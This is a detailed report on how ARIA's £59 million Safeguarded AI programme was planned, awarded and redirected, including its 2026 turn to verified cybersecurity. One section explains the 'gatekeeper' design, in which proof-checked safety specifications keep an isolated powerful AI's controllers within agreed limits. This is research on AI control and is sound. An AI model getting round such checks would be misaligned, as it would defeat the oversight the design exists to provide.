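# The budget of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and how it has been spent

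## What the programme is and how its £59 million was first divided

Safeguarded AI is a research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds high-risk research. Its teams develop mathematical tools for proving that an AI system, or its output, stays within agreed limits. ARIA describes the programme as "backed by £59m". This is the planned total for the programme's whole life, and is separate from the amounts ARIA has committed to named teams and paid them so far.

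The launch announcement, ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), spread the money over four years. The schedule is now slightly shorter. According to Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, work began in mid-2024 and is due to end at the close of 2027. (A thesis, at ARIA, is the document in which a programme's director sets out its aims and reasoning.)

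David "davidad" Dalrymple, a software engineer who had co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, founded the programme and led it for almost three years. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) records that he then handed it over to Nora Ammann, who had helped shape it from the start. Dalrymple stayed on as Technical Advisor, and Ammann signed the May 2026 thesis as Programme Director.

It is unclear who directs the programme now. In late November 2026 its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, still carried the news of Ammann's appointment but showed no director in the team. In early December the agency's list of directors, ARIA's *Our team*, included neither her nor Dalrymple. The programme page also places Safeguarded AI in the research field Trust Everything, Everywhere, where another director, Alex Obadia, already runs a programme. In May, Ammann had placed it in a different field, Mathematics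 for Safe AI. The move might mean that Obadia has succeeded her, but neither page lists him as the programme's director.

### ARIA and its budget

Parliament created ARIA by an Act of 2022 to pursue scientific and technological breakthroughs where the risk of failure is high. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) sponsors the agency. The government gave it £800 million for its first five years, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses*, and in June 2025 promised at least £1 billion for the four years to 2030. The current settlement provides £184 million for the financial year 2025–26, then £220 million, £300 million, £300 million and £400 million, which makes £1.22 billion over the four years to 2030 (DSIT, 2025). Safeguarded AI's £59 million equals about 7% of the original £800 million.

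ARIA gives its programme directors much of the control over this money. It typically appoints them for three years, with a possible two-year extension. A director defines a programme, funds the teams that carry it out, which ARIA calls Creators, and sets their technical goals. In ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026), Matt Clifford, then the agency's chair, wrote that directors need the freedom both to quickly expand what works and to stop projects and move the money elsewhere.

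One effect is that ARIA does not try to spend up to its limit. In 2025–26 it spent £152.3 million of the £183.9 million Parliament had authorised, and it sees the flexibility to hold money back as a way of securing value. At the end of March 2026 it had active research agreements worth £514.1 million, while its research spending over the previous two financial years came to £145 million. Most of its agreements run for several years, so ARIA can sign a large award long before it pays out the money.

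### The gatekeeper

In the original thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) argued that the usual ways of testing AI can uncover faults but give little reason for confidence when they find none, because users will put the model into situations that no tester tried. In an evaluation, testers put a finite set of questions to a model and estimate how often it answers unsafely. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst output they can. Dalrymple wanted a limit on the probability of harm that would hold across an infinite range of starting conditions, which requires a proof.

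He proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check another AI's proposed actions against a mathematical model of the surroundings and a written safety specification. ARIA regularly used the electricity grid as an example. Balancing supply and demand on Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022–23, according to ARIA's announcement, so even a small improvement would be worth a great deal. But operators cannot let an unreliable AI experiment on the grid.

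Under the gatekeeper plan, engineers would first write down a model of the grid with the help of AI assistants: how generators, lines and batteries behave, and how demand varies. The model would have to cover two kinds of uncertainty. Some things are random with known odds, such as the error in a wind forecast. Others are simply unknown, such as how many households have put solar panels on their roofs since the last survey. To handle the second kind the engineers would describe a whole class of possible grids instead of a single one. Next they would write the specification, for instance a ceiling on the probability of a blackout within a given period. The condition for safety is then that, for every model *M* in the class,

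P*ₘ*(harm) ≤ *p*,

where P*ₘ*(harm) is the probability of the harmful outcome if *M* is the true description and *p* is the level of risk that society has agreed to accept.

A powerful AI, kept in isolation, would then train a controller for the grid and search for a proof that the controller meets the condition. Such a proof may be extremely hard to find but can be much easier to check, and the checker can be a program so simple that people can verify it by hand. So nobody would have to trust the AI that found the proof. Once the controller was running, a second, more cautious controller would stand by to take over whenever a safety check failed.

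The guarantee covers only behaviour that some model in the class allows for. If the real grid behaves differently, there may be a blackout even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple therefore wanted teams of people to audit the models, so the modelling language had to be readable by humans as well as precise enough for a proof checker. He also wanted software that would compare incoming measurements with the model and raise an alarm when they diverged. He was not certain that AI could find the proofs, so as a fallback the programme would explore a weaker assurance, based on statistical estimates that are sure to be right only in the limit of unlimited computation.

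### Why the plan needed several kinds of team

Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas (TAs), each meant to answer one objection from sceptics. They argued that nobody can formally specify what "safe" means in the real world; that, even with a specification, training an AI that provably meets it would be uneconomic; and that, even if someone trained one, industry would go on using ordinary AI.

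TA1 covered modelling. An electricity grid, for example, combines continuous flows of power with switches that are on or off and failures that strike at random, and mathematicians have separate modelling languages for each. In the opening call, for the theory strand TA1.1, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) asked for a common language that could express and combine all three. ARIA hoped to follow the precedent of Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the theory that underlies modern databases. TA1.2 and TA1.3 were to turn the theory into usable software. For these strands, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) sought developers to build proof checkers, a system for tracking changes to models, and interfaces through which specialists in a field could write and inspect the models.

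The value of *p* cannot be calculated mathematically, however, because somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and on whose behalf. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) invited economists, lawyers and social and political scientists to work on TA1.4, which covered this decision. One of its suggested topics was the "societal risk curve", a graph already common in nuclear power and aviation that plots the frequency of accidents against the number of people they kill.

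The machine-learning area was to adapt leading AI models for the gatekeeper's tasks. ARIA's call for that area, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), listed four: helping experts to build models of the world, reasoning consistently from those models, verifying that a plan is safe, and training controllers that can pass the safety check. ARIA wanted one non-profit organisation to do all of it, under strict security and unusually demanding governance, because of the risk of misuse. A tool that reliably meets any specification will also meet a harmful one.

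The applications area supplied the test users. ARIA's call for it, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), was open to product developers and to organisations that might use their products, in fields such as energy, transport, telecommunications, supply chains and clinical trials. Their first job was to find out what operators needed and to write a graded series of test problems for the other teams. ARIA aimed to have an operator using the technology in real work by 2028. It excluded verified software, meaning programs with a mathematical proof of correctness, from this call because it thought the AI community already regarded that application as possible and valuable, and because it preferred systems in which software controls physical equipment. In 2026 ARIA turned to cybersecurity, and therefore to proving software correct.

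ARIA has renumbered these areas, so its documents are easy to misread. Originally TA1 was "Scaffolding", TA2 was machine learning and TA3 was applications. Since the May 2026 thesis there have been only two areas, TA1, now called "Tooling", and TA2, which is applications. "TA2" in a 2025 document therefore means the machine-learning area, which *Safeguarded AI*, an ARIA archive of the old calls, marks as cancelled. The social and legal strand was TA2.4 in April 2024 and had become TA1.4 by the time ARIA invited applications for it.

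### The original division of the money

ARIA published five calls over twelve months. It stated a sum in each and split most of the sums into two phases, with the second depending on the results of the first. The amounts below are what ARIA offered before it chose recipients.

| Part of the programme | Date of call | First phase | Teams expected | Second phase | Teams expected | Total |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
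| TA1.1: theory | 11 April 2024 | £3.5m | 10–16 | £1.9m (estimate) | — | £5.4m |
| TA1.2 and TA1.3: software and interfaces | 11 February 2025 | £14.2m | 3–6 | No second phase | — | £14.2m |
| TA1.4: social and legal questions | 15 October 2024 | £3.4m | 2–6 | £1.0m | — | £4.4m |
| Machine-learning area | 2 April 2025 | £1.0m | Up to 5 | £18.0m | 1 | £19.0m |
| Applications area | 7 August 2024 | £5.4m | About 10 | £8.4m | 2–4 | £13.8m |
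| **All calls** | | **£27.5m** | | **£29.3m** | | **£56.8m** |

TA1 as a whole had £24.0 million, or 42% of the £56.8 million assigned in the calls. The machine-learning area had £19.0 million (33%) and the applications area £13.8 million (24%). This left about £2.2 million of the headline budget unassigned. ARIA put the second phase of the applications area at £8.4 million in the call's summary but at £8.2 million later in the call. With the lower figure, the calls add up to £56.6 million and leave £2.4 million unassigned.

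These figures are upper limits and estimates, and ARIA could spend less. It warned in the machine-learning call that it might fund no team for the second phase if none inspired enough confidence.

The sums per team vary widely. Awards for mathematical theory would average between roughly £220,000 and £350,000, depending on how many ARIA made, which is the scale of a small university project. Software teams could expect between £2.4 million and £4.7 million each on average. The £18 million for machine learning, almost a third of the money on offer, was to go to a single organisation, which might not exist yet because new founding teams could apply.

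### Why theory came first and the rest in stages

Theory came first because, as ARIA said in its April 2024 call, the bulk of the programme's thesis depended on whether work towards the common language gained traction. Without that language, the software developers would have nothing to implement and the AI models would have no formal notation to write their proofs in. Theory was also cheap. The first phase tested the assumption behind nearly all the other spending for at most £3.5 million, about 6% of the headline budget.

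The applications call, for test users, came second. Dalrymple had planned to leave it until last, but he brought it forward after outside experts who commented on his thesis persuaded him that the programme could end up with tools that nobody in industry had a use for. The machine-learning call was third in his revised thesis, but ARIA issued it last of the five.

ARIA's reasons for splitting the money into phases varied by area. In the theory area, it wanted to explore many approaches for the first year or so and then concentrate on one. A single lead author, chosen from the first group, would write a definition of the language about as long as a dissertation. In the applications area, the ten or so pilot teams would draft their models by hand because the AI tools for this were not yet available. The two to four teams that continued would have those tools and enough money to build a product.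 The second phase of TA1.4 was to study the technology's effects on society, and ARIA did not expect to open it until around late 2026, when there would be something more concrete to study.

ARIA split its machine learning funding into two phases, mainly out of caution about making a single large commitment. In the first phase, it would fund up to five teams, each equivalent to one or two full-time people, to spend three and a half months writing a detailed technical and organisational plan. ARIA said this would let more groups prepare a serious proposal and reduce the risk of the £18 million award. Groups without first-phase money could still compete for that award.

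TA1.2 and TA1.3 had only one phase. ARIA intended to award funding for the full 27 or 30 months and to decide after twelve whether each team should continue. The first year was largely for establishing what the other teams needed. Developers who did that well could continue and perhaps expand, while ARIA would close any project for which it saw no workable way forward.

The machine-learning call also set out a timetable that all the parts had to meet. The theorists were to deliver the full specification of their language in September 2026. The software teams were to finish implementing it by August or September 2027 and pass the code to the machine-learning organisation for maintenance. The applications teams were to deliver working products or real pilots by the end of 2027. This left about a year to turn a new mathematical language into professional software, and only a few months between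 the finished software and the finished products. A delay in the theory work would have pushed everything else past the end of the programme.

Just over half of the money on offer, £29.3 million, was for second phases, so ARIA could withhold or redirect it without breaking a contract. ARIA soon redirected the largest part, £18 million meant for machine learning, to TA1, according to Ammann.

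## Which teams received money, and how much

By the end of September 2025, ARIA had signed 51 awards (grants or contracts) for Safeguarded AI, worth about £29.7 million, or half of the headline budget. ARIA had promised this money but not necessarily paid it. The totals below also stop at the end of September, which was the end of the last full quarter before ARIA published its change of plan on 28 November 2025.

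### From application to award

Applicants sent ARIA a full proposal without first submitting an outline, and ARIA signed an agreement with each team it chose. Applications for the applications area were open from 12 August to 2 October 2024, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2024), a notice from a publicly funded business network. ARIA would pay the whole cost of a project where necessary and did not require applicants to contribute money. In its call, ARIA (2024) welcomed individuals, companies of any size and non-profit research organisations, and hoped to start work in November or December. It signed the first agreement in this area on 17 December 2024 and the last on 26 February 2025.

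An agreement could be a grant or a contract, as announced on Find a Tender (2024), the government's procurement website. Universities always received grants, and most companies received contracts. ARIA normally expects most of the work to take place in the UK, though it also funds teams elsewhere.

### The totals beside the ceilings

The values come from the contract lists ARIA publishes each quarter. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2024) for April to June 2024 contains no Safeguarded AI awards. The first appear in ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2024) for July to September. Each entry names the programme but not the technical area, so the technical areas given below are inferred from each award's date, length and recipient, and checked against the teams on ARIA's project pages.

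| Part of the programme | Teams expected | Awards signed | Value signed | First-phase ceiling | Signed as share of ceiling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TA1.1: theory | 10–16 | 22 | £5.52m | £3.5m | 158% |
| TA1.2 and TA1.3: software and interfaces | 3–6 | 8 | £15.15m | £14.2m | 107% |
| TA1.4: social and legal questions | 2–6 | 6 | £3.07m | £3.4m | 90% |
| Machine-learning area | Up to 5 | 2 | £0.21m | £1.0m | 21% |
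| Applications area | About 10 | 9 | £4.85m | £5.4m | 90% |
| Not matched to an area | — | 4 | £0.91m | — | — |
| **All awards** | | **51** | **£29.70m** | **£27.5m** | **108%** |

ARIA therefore went over its published ceilings in the two technical parts of TA1 and stayed under them everywhere else.

### Theory (TA1.1)

Theory had the largest overrun. ARIA signed £5.5 million in first awards alone, slightly more than the £5.4 million it had planned for both phases. The overrun came from funding more teams, as ARIA lists 22 projects, more than the 10 to 16 it had expected, and the average award of about £251,000 was within the range the call implied.

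Most recipients were universities. The largest award, £682,304 over 24 months, went to Oxford for Sam Staton's project on categorical probability. Categorical probability restates probability theory using category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures combine, so that researchers can build a model of a large system from models of its parts.

Birmingham received £596,349 for Mirco Giacobbe's project on "supermartingale certificates", which is directly relevant to the gatekeeper's safety condition. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected value never rises as a system runs. If it is never negative and is at least 1 whenever the system is in an unsafe state, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state cannot exceed the quantity's starting value. If it starts at 0.001, the risk is at most one in a thousand, however long the system runs. A computer can check such a certificate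 without simulating every possible future.

The smaller sums included £51,560 and £67,750 for two independent researchers, and £64,560 for the University of Pisa to work on ways to measure how much two systems differ in behaviour.

Two of the 22 projects have no award under the name of their lead organisation: Vanessa Kosoy's, at the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), and Stefano Gogioso's, at the company Hashberg. A grant of £345,117 to Ashgro, an American non-profit that administers money for other research groups, probably belongs to ALTER. It is less clear which award belongs to Hashberg. ARIA's list contains two identical Oxford grants of £89,484, both dated 25 September 2024. The total above includes only one, on the assumption that the other is a printing error. If it is a separate award, the theory total is £5.6 million.

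By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* marked seven of the theory projects as closed:

- Ohad Kammar's at Edinburgh
- Fabio Zanasi's at University College London (UCL)
- Alexandra Silva's at UCL and Cornell
- Nobuko Yoshida's at Oxford
- Kosoy's at ALTER
- Gogioso's at Hashberg
- the project at the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification

The other 15, including Staton's and Giacobbe's, were still active. ARIA doesn't say why the rest were closed, and "closed" may mean only that a project reached its planned end. All but one of the original grants were for 12 months and would have run out by November 2025, so ARIA must have given at least 14 projects more time. It had originally planned to move from many approaches to one after about a year.

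### Software and interfaces (TA1.2 and TA1.3)

More than half of the money went to the software teams. ARIA signed eight awards worth £15.1 million, two of them with sister organisations, the Topos Institute in the United States and Topos Research UK. If those two count as one team, there are seven teams, more than the three to six expected.

Three recipients hold two-thirds of this money. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) for July to September 2025 gives £3,998,455 to Obsidian Systems, an American software consultancy; £3,202,021 to Ink & Switch, a research lab known for tools that let people edit documents together; and £3,039,947 to HASH, a company that builds software for modelling and simulation. The other awards were:

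- £1,439,364 to Topos Research UK
- £1,140,529 to the Topos Institute
- £994,424 to Zeroth Research, over 15 months
- £759,728 to UCL
- £574,961 to Adjoint Labs, signed in June

ARIA had offered 27 months for the proof checkers and version control of TA1.2 and 30 months for the interfaces of TA1.3. Obsidian and the two Topos bodies are listed at 27 months, so they are probably working on TA1.2, while HASH, listed at 30 months, is probably working on TA1.3. Ink & Switch is listed at 42 months, which may be a misprint, since that would run until January 2029, a year after the programme is due to end.

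VAT might explain most of the £0.95 million overrun. Since late 2024, the lists have included VAT where it applies. If the contracts with HASH, Adjoint Labs and Topos Research UK all carry VAT at 20%, the tax comes to about £0.84 million.

### Social and legal questions (TA1.4)

ARIA funded six teams, the most it had expected to fund, for a total of £3.1 million. The largest award was more than 30 times the smallest. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) for April to June 2025 lists £1,150,801 for the University of Warwick. ARIA says Markus Brill's team there is applying social choice theory to safety. Social choice theory is the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, in this case about how much risk is acceptable.

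The AI & Democracy Foundation received £849,988 for Aviv Ovadya's work on how groups of citizens might deliberate over what an AI system should be required to do. The Institute for Law & AI received £34,272 for a nine-month project, led by Cullen O'Keefe, on AI systems that follow the law.

ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) for January to March 2025 lists the other three. Birmingham received £583,279 to develop ways to verify that an AI system is safe without exposing private information. The Meaning Alignment Institute received £299,367 for formal models of society. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, received £152,625 to study how an organisation developing advanced AI should govern itself. This study was useful preparation for the machine-learning area, whose £18 million was to go to an organisation of that kind.

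### Machine-learning area, first phase

ARIA spent far less here than it had planned. In July 2025 it signed three-month agreements with the Manufacturing Technology Centre, an engineering research organisation, for £99,975 and with Recursive Safeguarding, a small company, for £106,750. When it invited bids for the £18 million, ARIA wrote that it had funded "a handful of teams" in the first phase, which suggests there were more than two.

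Conjecture, a London AI safety company, may have been a third team funded in the first phase. ARIA paid it £25,594 for a research project in September 2025, but ARIA's lists of awards up to then don't include one to Conjecture. That payment alone was above the £25,000 threshold for listing, so the award should have appeared in a quarterly list. Even with a third award of about the same size, the first phase would have cost around £0.3 million of the £1.0 million on offer.

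The teams also had less time than the three and a half months in the call. ARIA signed the agreements on 10 and 18 July, and full proposals for the £18 million were due on 1 October.

### Applications area, first phase

ARIA had expected to sign ten awards and signed nine, worth £4.8 million in total. The largest was £818,134 for HASH, listed in ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2024) for October to December 2024.

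Other companies that received money included Net AI, which makes software for telecommunications networks (£501,900), and Lindus Health, which runs clinical trials (£119,189). ARIA's call listed both fields. Mind Foundry, an AI company, received £549,324.

The remaining five awards went to universities. Oxford received two, of £769,154 and £499,999, and Birmingham (£623,522), Exeter (£504,257) and York (£460,329) received one each. So universities received 59% of the money in the area that was meant to bring in industry. They may have worked with industrial partners, who would not appear in the lists, but no electricity network, telecoms operator or other large infrastructure operator is listed as a direct recipient. ARIA aimed to have such an operator using the technology by 2028.

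### Awards that do not fit an area

Four awards, worth £0.9 million, carry the programme's name but match none of the calls with any confidence.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, received £85,560 without a competition. The money was almost certainly for a report on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which are mechanisms built into AI chips to verify or restrict how people use the chips. ARIA had earlier announced that it would buy a report on this subject for about £85,000.

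Metaculus, which runs a forecasting website, received £497,156 over 13 months. Edinburgh received £283,061 over 36 months, so its project would run until June 2028, after the programme's planned end. HASH signed a one-month letter of intent for £44,099 six weeks before its £3.0 million software contract, probably so it could start early. The larger contract may include that sum, in which case the total above counts it twice.

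ARIA has also funded related work outside the programme. Between April and September 2025 it made 13 awards, together worth £4.4 million, in the field Mathematics for Safe AI, including £499,977 to Redwood Research, an American AI safety organisation. The money came from a separate £5 million fund for small, exploratory projects and does not count towards Safeguarded AI's total.

### Who received the money

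The median award was about £307,000, but the three largest contracts, all for software, make up 34% of the total value ARIA had signed.

| Kind of recipient | Awards | Value | Share of value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Companies | 13 | £14.8m | 50% |
| Universities | 25 | £9.6m | 32% |
| Non-profits | 11 | £5.2m | 18% |
| Individuals | 2 | £0.1m | 0.4% |

Universities received half of the awards but a third of the money, because most of theirs are small theory grants. At least £11.2 million, or 38%, went to organisations based abroad, nearly all of them American. Obsidian and Ink & Switch received £7.2 million of that. These awards may still fit ARIA's preference for work done in the UK, since a foreign organisation can employ people in Britain, but the lists do not include the place of work.

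They also don't give a recipient's legal form or home country, so these shares rely on public information about each organisation and could be off by a few percentage points. Zeroth Research alone, counted here as a British company, accounts for 3% of the total.

### What the contract lists leave out

The list excludes awards of £25,000 or less. These are unlikely to change the total much, as the smallest listed award is above £34,000.

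Amendments matter more, because ARIA publishes a change to an agreement only if it exceeds 50% of the original value. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) for January to March records one such change, an increase in Topos Research UK's theory grant from £475,000 to £1,072,446 in January 2026. Most of the 15 active theory projects have had extra time without a published amendment, so ARIA may have spent more on theory than the published figures show.

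The lists also make it hard to work out what ARIA has paid, because they give the payee and date of each invoice over £25,000 but not the programme. Oxford and UCL hold awards from several ARIA programmes, so there is no way to tell which programme each of their invoices belongs to.

The payment record has gaps even for recipients with a single award. The Glasgow Lab for AI Verification had a 12-month grant of £334,686, but its published invoices total only about £162,000 up to September 2025, a month after the grant was due to end. Most were for between £25,000 and £30,000, so others may have fallen below the threshold for publication. Net AI's record is more complete, with monthly invoices of over £30,000 each. By September 2025, about eight months into its 15-month contract, these totalled £224,000, or 45% of its award.

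ARIA's own costs of running the programme are not visible either. The agency had 76 staff in September 2025, and since July 2024 it has had an agreement worth up to £9 million with PACE-XL, a company that helps manage its programmes. It does not break down its staff costs or the PACE-XL agreement by programme. The lists also do not show whether the £59 million has to cover such costs or is only for research teams.

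### Freedom of information

Outsiders cannot force ARIA to release the missing information. According to ARIA's *Reporting and policies*, the agency is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which gives anyone the right to ask a public body for information it holds. People can still request information about ARIA's environmental impact under separate regulations.

When the bill to create ARIA went through Parliament in 2021, Labour MPs tried to bring the agency under the Freedom of Information Act. They argued that an agency with so much public money and so much freedom to fail needed more scrutiny, and that DARPA, the American defence research agency that inspired ARIA, has to answer information requests under US law. Ministers replied that handling requests would burden a small organisation meant to move quickly, and that annual accounts and audits by the National Audit Office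 would provide accountability. Parliament passed the bill without the change.

Annual accounts are a weak substitute for Safeguarded AI's missing details, which concern individual projects. The quarterly lists are much more useful, despite their errors. British universities hold 22 of the 51 awards and, unlike ARIA, are subject to freedom of information law. Anyone can therefore ask them what they have received from ARIA, although they may withhold commercially sensitive details. The companies that hold half of the money don't have to answer such requests.

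## How the plan was changed in 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025 ARIA cancelled the largest award it had planned, £18 million for a single machine-learning organisation. A few months later it dropped the £8.4 million second phase of the applications area, which would have paid for products in fields such as energy and clinical trials. It assigned the £18 million to tools for mathematical proof and began funding cybersecurity. The sums it has published for the programme now total more than £59 million.

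### The £18 million award

ARIA opened the competition on 25 June 2025, with a deadline of 1 October. One non-profit based in the UK would receive the whole sum and work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. Companies and universities could not hold the grant, because ARIA did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security, but they could set up an affiliated non-profit with a separate board and legal structure. That board's sole mission would be to make sure the organisation developed and released its AI in the service of humanity.

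The call allowed applicants up to ten pages to answer five technical questions and up to 40 pages to answer nine organisational ones. They had to explain, for instance, how they would stop the organisation's inventions from passing to another owner after a restructuring. They also needed evidence that, if they won, other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million, a fifth of what ARIA would provide.

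ARIA asked applicants to measure how well off-the-shelf tools already performed each of the four machine-learning tasks. They then had to predict how far the scores would rise over two years, allowing for both general progress in AI and their own work. If general progress would account for most of the rise, ARIA had little reason to spend £18 million on the award.

Dalrymple came to think that it would. He described the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview dated 28 November. Close to the deadline, he told Ammann and Ant Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer, that he would more likely than not select nobody. Rowstron asked what would happen if they stopped there and then. Dalrymple had not thought this possible so late, but he quickly agreed, and so did Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive.

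The interview appeared eleven days after the date on which ARIA had planned to give applicants its decision. ARIA had reserved the right to fund nobody, and the first-phase agreements on its contract lists came to only about £0.2 million, so the phased design kept ARIA's losses small. But a complete bid required applicants to write 30 to 50 pages of planning and secure £3.6 million in conditional promises from other funders, and ARIA never made the award.

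Dalrymple's reason was the speed of AI progress. He said each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected, and tests by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, showed the same trend. He now expected many of the abilities the award would have funded to arrive soon without it.

Later evidence supports him on writing proofs. In its 2026 cybersecurity call, ARIA cited a benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, who gave off-the-shelf language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that each met its specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for such proofs, but on only 27% in Lean, a proof assistant that mathematicians also use. In November 2026, people at Google DeepMind worked with a system called AlphaProof Code to produce a proof for the protocol behind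 the messaging app Signal (Ferreira, 2026, *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*), so an AI company had developed this ability without ARIA's £18 million.

However, both results concern software. The machine-learning organisation was also meant to help experts build models of physical systems such as the electricity grid, and to train controllers that could pass a safety check. Success with encryption protocols is weak evidence that either task can be done. Progress at AI companies also does not create the independent, tightly governed non-profit that most of the application was about.

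The machine-learning organisation was also meant to maintain the software teams' code, so the cancellation left nobody to do it. In the May 2026 thesis, ARIA still listed maintaining the open-source tools after the programme ends as an unsolved problem.

### The second phase of the applications area

ARIA had planned to choose two to four applications teams in July 2026 and give them £8.4 million to build products. In early 2026 it announced that it would not open the funding call for these teams.

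The applications area also had a political purpose, which was to show with a working product that companies could profit from powerful AI without giving everyone direct access to it. This mattered most if the riskiest AI might stay out of general use, but ARIA concluded that rapid progress had ruled that out. In the May thesis, Ammann added that an international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

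This explains why a demonstration would have less political influence, but it does not show that the products would be less useful. In the same thesis, ARIA still valued uses such as grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trials at hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

ARIA let all of the pilot projects run to their planned end and considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress. It did not say that the pilots had failed. ARIA singles out HASH's work on medicine supply chains, for which the company interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and began working with industrial partners.

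The case for urgency in cybersecurity is stronger. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Models Crack ‘Hardest’ UK Cybersecurity Test* (2026), two OpenAI models solved the hardest cyberattack test that the UK's AI Security Institute had designed. The institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, admitted that the pace had surprised it and saw no evidence that it would slow. Dalrymple also argued that teams in information technology find out much faster whether something works. This matters in a programme with less than two years to run.

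### Why ARIA chose cybersecurity

In the November 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading idea was a formally verified firewall, meaning one with a mathematical proof that it is correct. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent their signals over dedicated wires, but many of these connections now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. A verified firewall could protect such a connection without redesigning the equipment at either end.

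Many attacks use an input that makes a program behave in a way its designers never intended. A proof that the program meets its specification can cover every possible input, so no input can cause misbehaviour that the specification rules out. DARPA had tested the idea in its HACMS programme, led by Kathleen Fisher, who later succeeded Gur at ARIA. Skilled attackers failed to break the verified components on real vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board.

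Cost has been the main obstacle to verifying software. ARIA's example is seL4, a small operating-system core. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or roughly one person-year for every 340 lines. AI could now do most of the proof search. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay from ARIA's side, asks whether AI-assisted verification could support an effort on the scale of Y2K, the worldwide repair of date errors in software before the year 2000.

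The proofs do not stop an attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password, and a specification may leave out something important. ARIA estimates that attacks of the kind proofs could prevent account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. From this it estimates that a robust solution would be worth £1 trillion a year or more worldwide, but that is the value of solving almost the whole problem, not a forecast of what the programme will achieve. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay from outside ARIA, says that more advanced AI could remove many of the practical barriers to formal verification, but not all.

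### The cybersecurity call and its eight projects

ARIA published a £20 million funding call on 20 May 2026. ARIA sought three to six building teams ("Blue Teams"), at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, to write important security software and prove it correct. One attacking team (the "Red Team") would receive £2 million to £3 million to try to break the results. No organisation could do both jobs. ARIA would give the building teams research funding but hire the attackers under a service contract, with payments tied to their reports.

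The work runs in eight-week cycles. For six weeks a building team writes and verifies a piece of software while the attackers watch. The attackers then have a week to break it. In the last week the builders study the attackers' report and agree a new, usually harder, target with ARIA.

One of ARIA's suggested targets is SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. A single fault in SSH software can give an intruder control of millions of machines. A team would at least prove that the internet-facing part of the program follows its specification whatever data it receives, and would ultimately aim to build a complete replacement that works with existing systems.

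Computing could take up to roughly half of an award. ARIA expected a typical team to have only two to four technical staff, but to budget up to £200,000 per cycle on average for computing. Allowing for ARIA's planned breaks, the fifteen months from September 2026 to November 2027 have room for about seven cycles, so a team could spend up to £1.4 million on computing.

By late November 2026, ARIA had announced eight projects with total funding of £22 million, an average of £2.75 million each. Their targets range from systems for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The funding and the number of teams both exceeded those in ARIA's call, as they had earlier for theory and software.

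It is unclear from ARIA's programme page, or from the average, whether the attacking team is one of the eight. If it is, the seven building teams would receive an average of £2.7 million to £2.9 million each, well within the range on offer. If it is not, the full cost would be £24 million to £25 million.

ARIA is still taking applications from building teams. The first rolling round opened on 4 September 2026 and closed on 31 October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect, and applicants were due to hear on 30 November. Under the rules of the May call, ARIA then has up to four weeks to sign an agreement, so it might not sign any award from this round until late December. ARIA expects to fund only a small number of projects this way and may fund none in a given round.

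ARIA's *Funding opportunities* still describes the rolling round as part of the £20 million call, although the eight projects have already used more than that. New awards would therefore add to the £22 million, at the same £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. ARIA has also said it may give extra money to a team whose software is ready for wider use.

### What the new figures add up to

In its May 2026 thesis, ARIA assigned the £18 million to TA1, described that area as "fully funded" and said it still had money to allocate for applications. It left open the possibility of another applications call in 2027.

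Without the two cancelled phases, the original calls come to £30.4 million. The new plans take the total well past the headline budget.

| Part of the plan | Kind of figure | Amount |
|---|---|---:|
| Original calls, without the two cancelled phases | Offered | £30.4m |
| Money moved from machine learning to TA1 | Planned | £18.0m |
| Eight cybersecurity projects | Announced | £22.0m |
| **Total** | | **£70.4m** |
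| Headline budget | Planned | £59.0m |
| **Difference** | | **£11.4m** |

The total combines upper limits, a planned transfer and announced awards, none of which are records of payments, so this difference is not evidence of an overspend.

After £18 million had gone to TA1, ARIA had £10.6 million left for new work, from the cancelled applications phase and the £2.2 million it had never assigned to a call. It then offered £20 million in the cybersecurity call and announced £22 million, both more than the amount left.

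Unused money from the original calls explains very little of it. By the end of September 2025 ARIA had signed awards worth £29.7 million, only £0.7 million less than the £30.4 million in the table, because overruns on theory and software had used up most of the savings elsewhere. The original calls also included £2.9 million for second phases of the theory and social strands. Never running them would save ARIA little, since its first theory awards cost more than both theory phases were meant to. About £10.7 million remains to be explained.

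Some of the money could come from projects that end early. Most of the software teams' twelve-month reviews were in the summer of 2026, and closing even two of the larger projects could free several million pounds. When Ammann took over, before these reviews, ARIA said there were no changes to TA1 contracts or funding.

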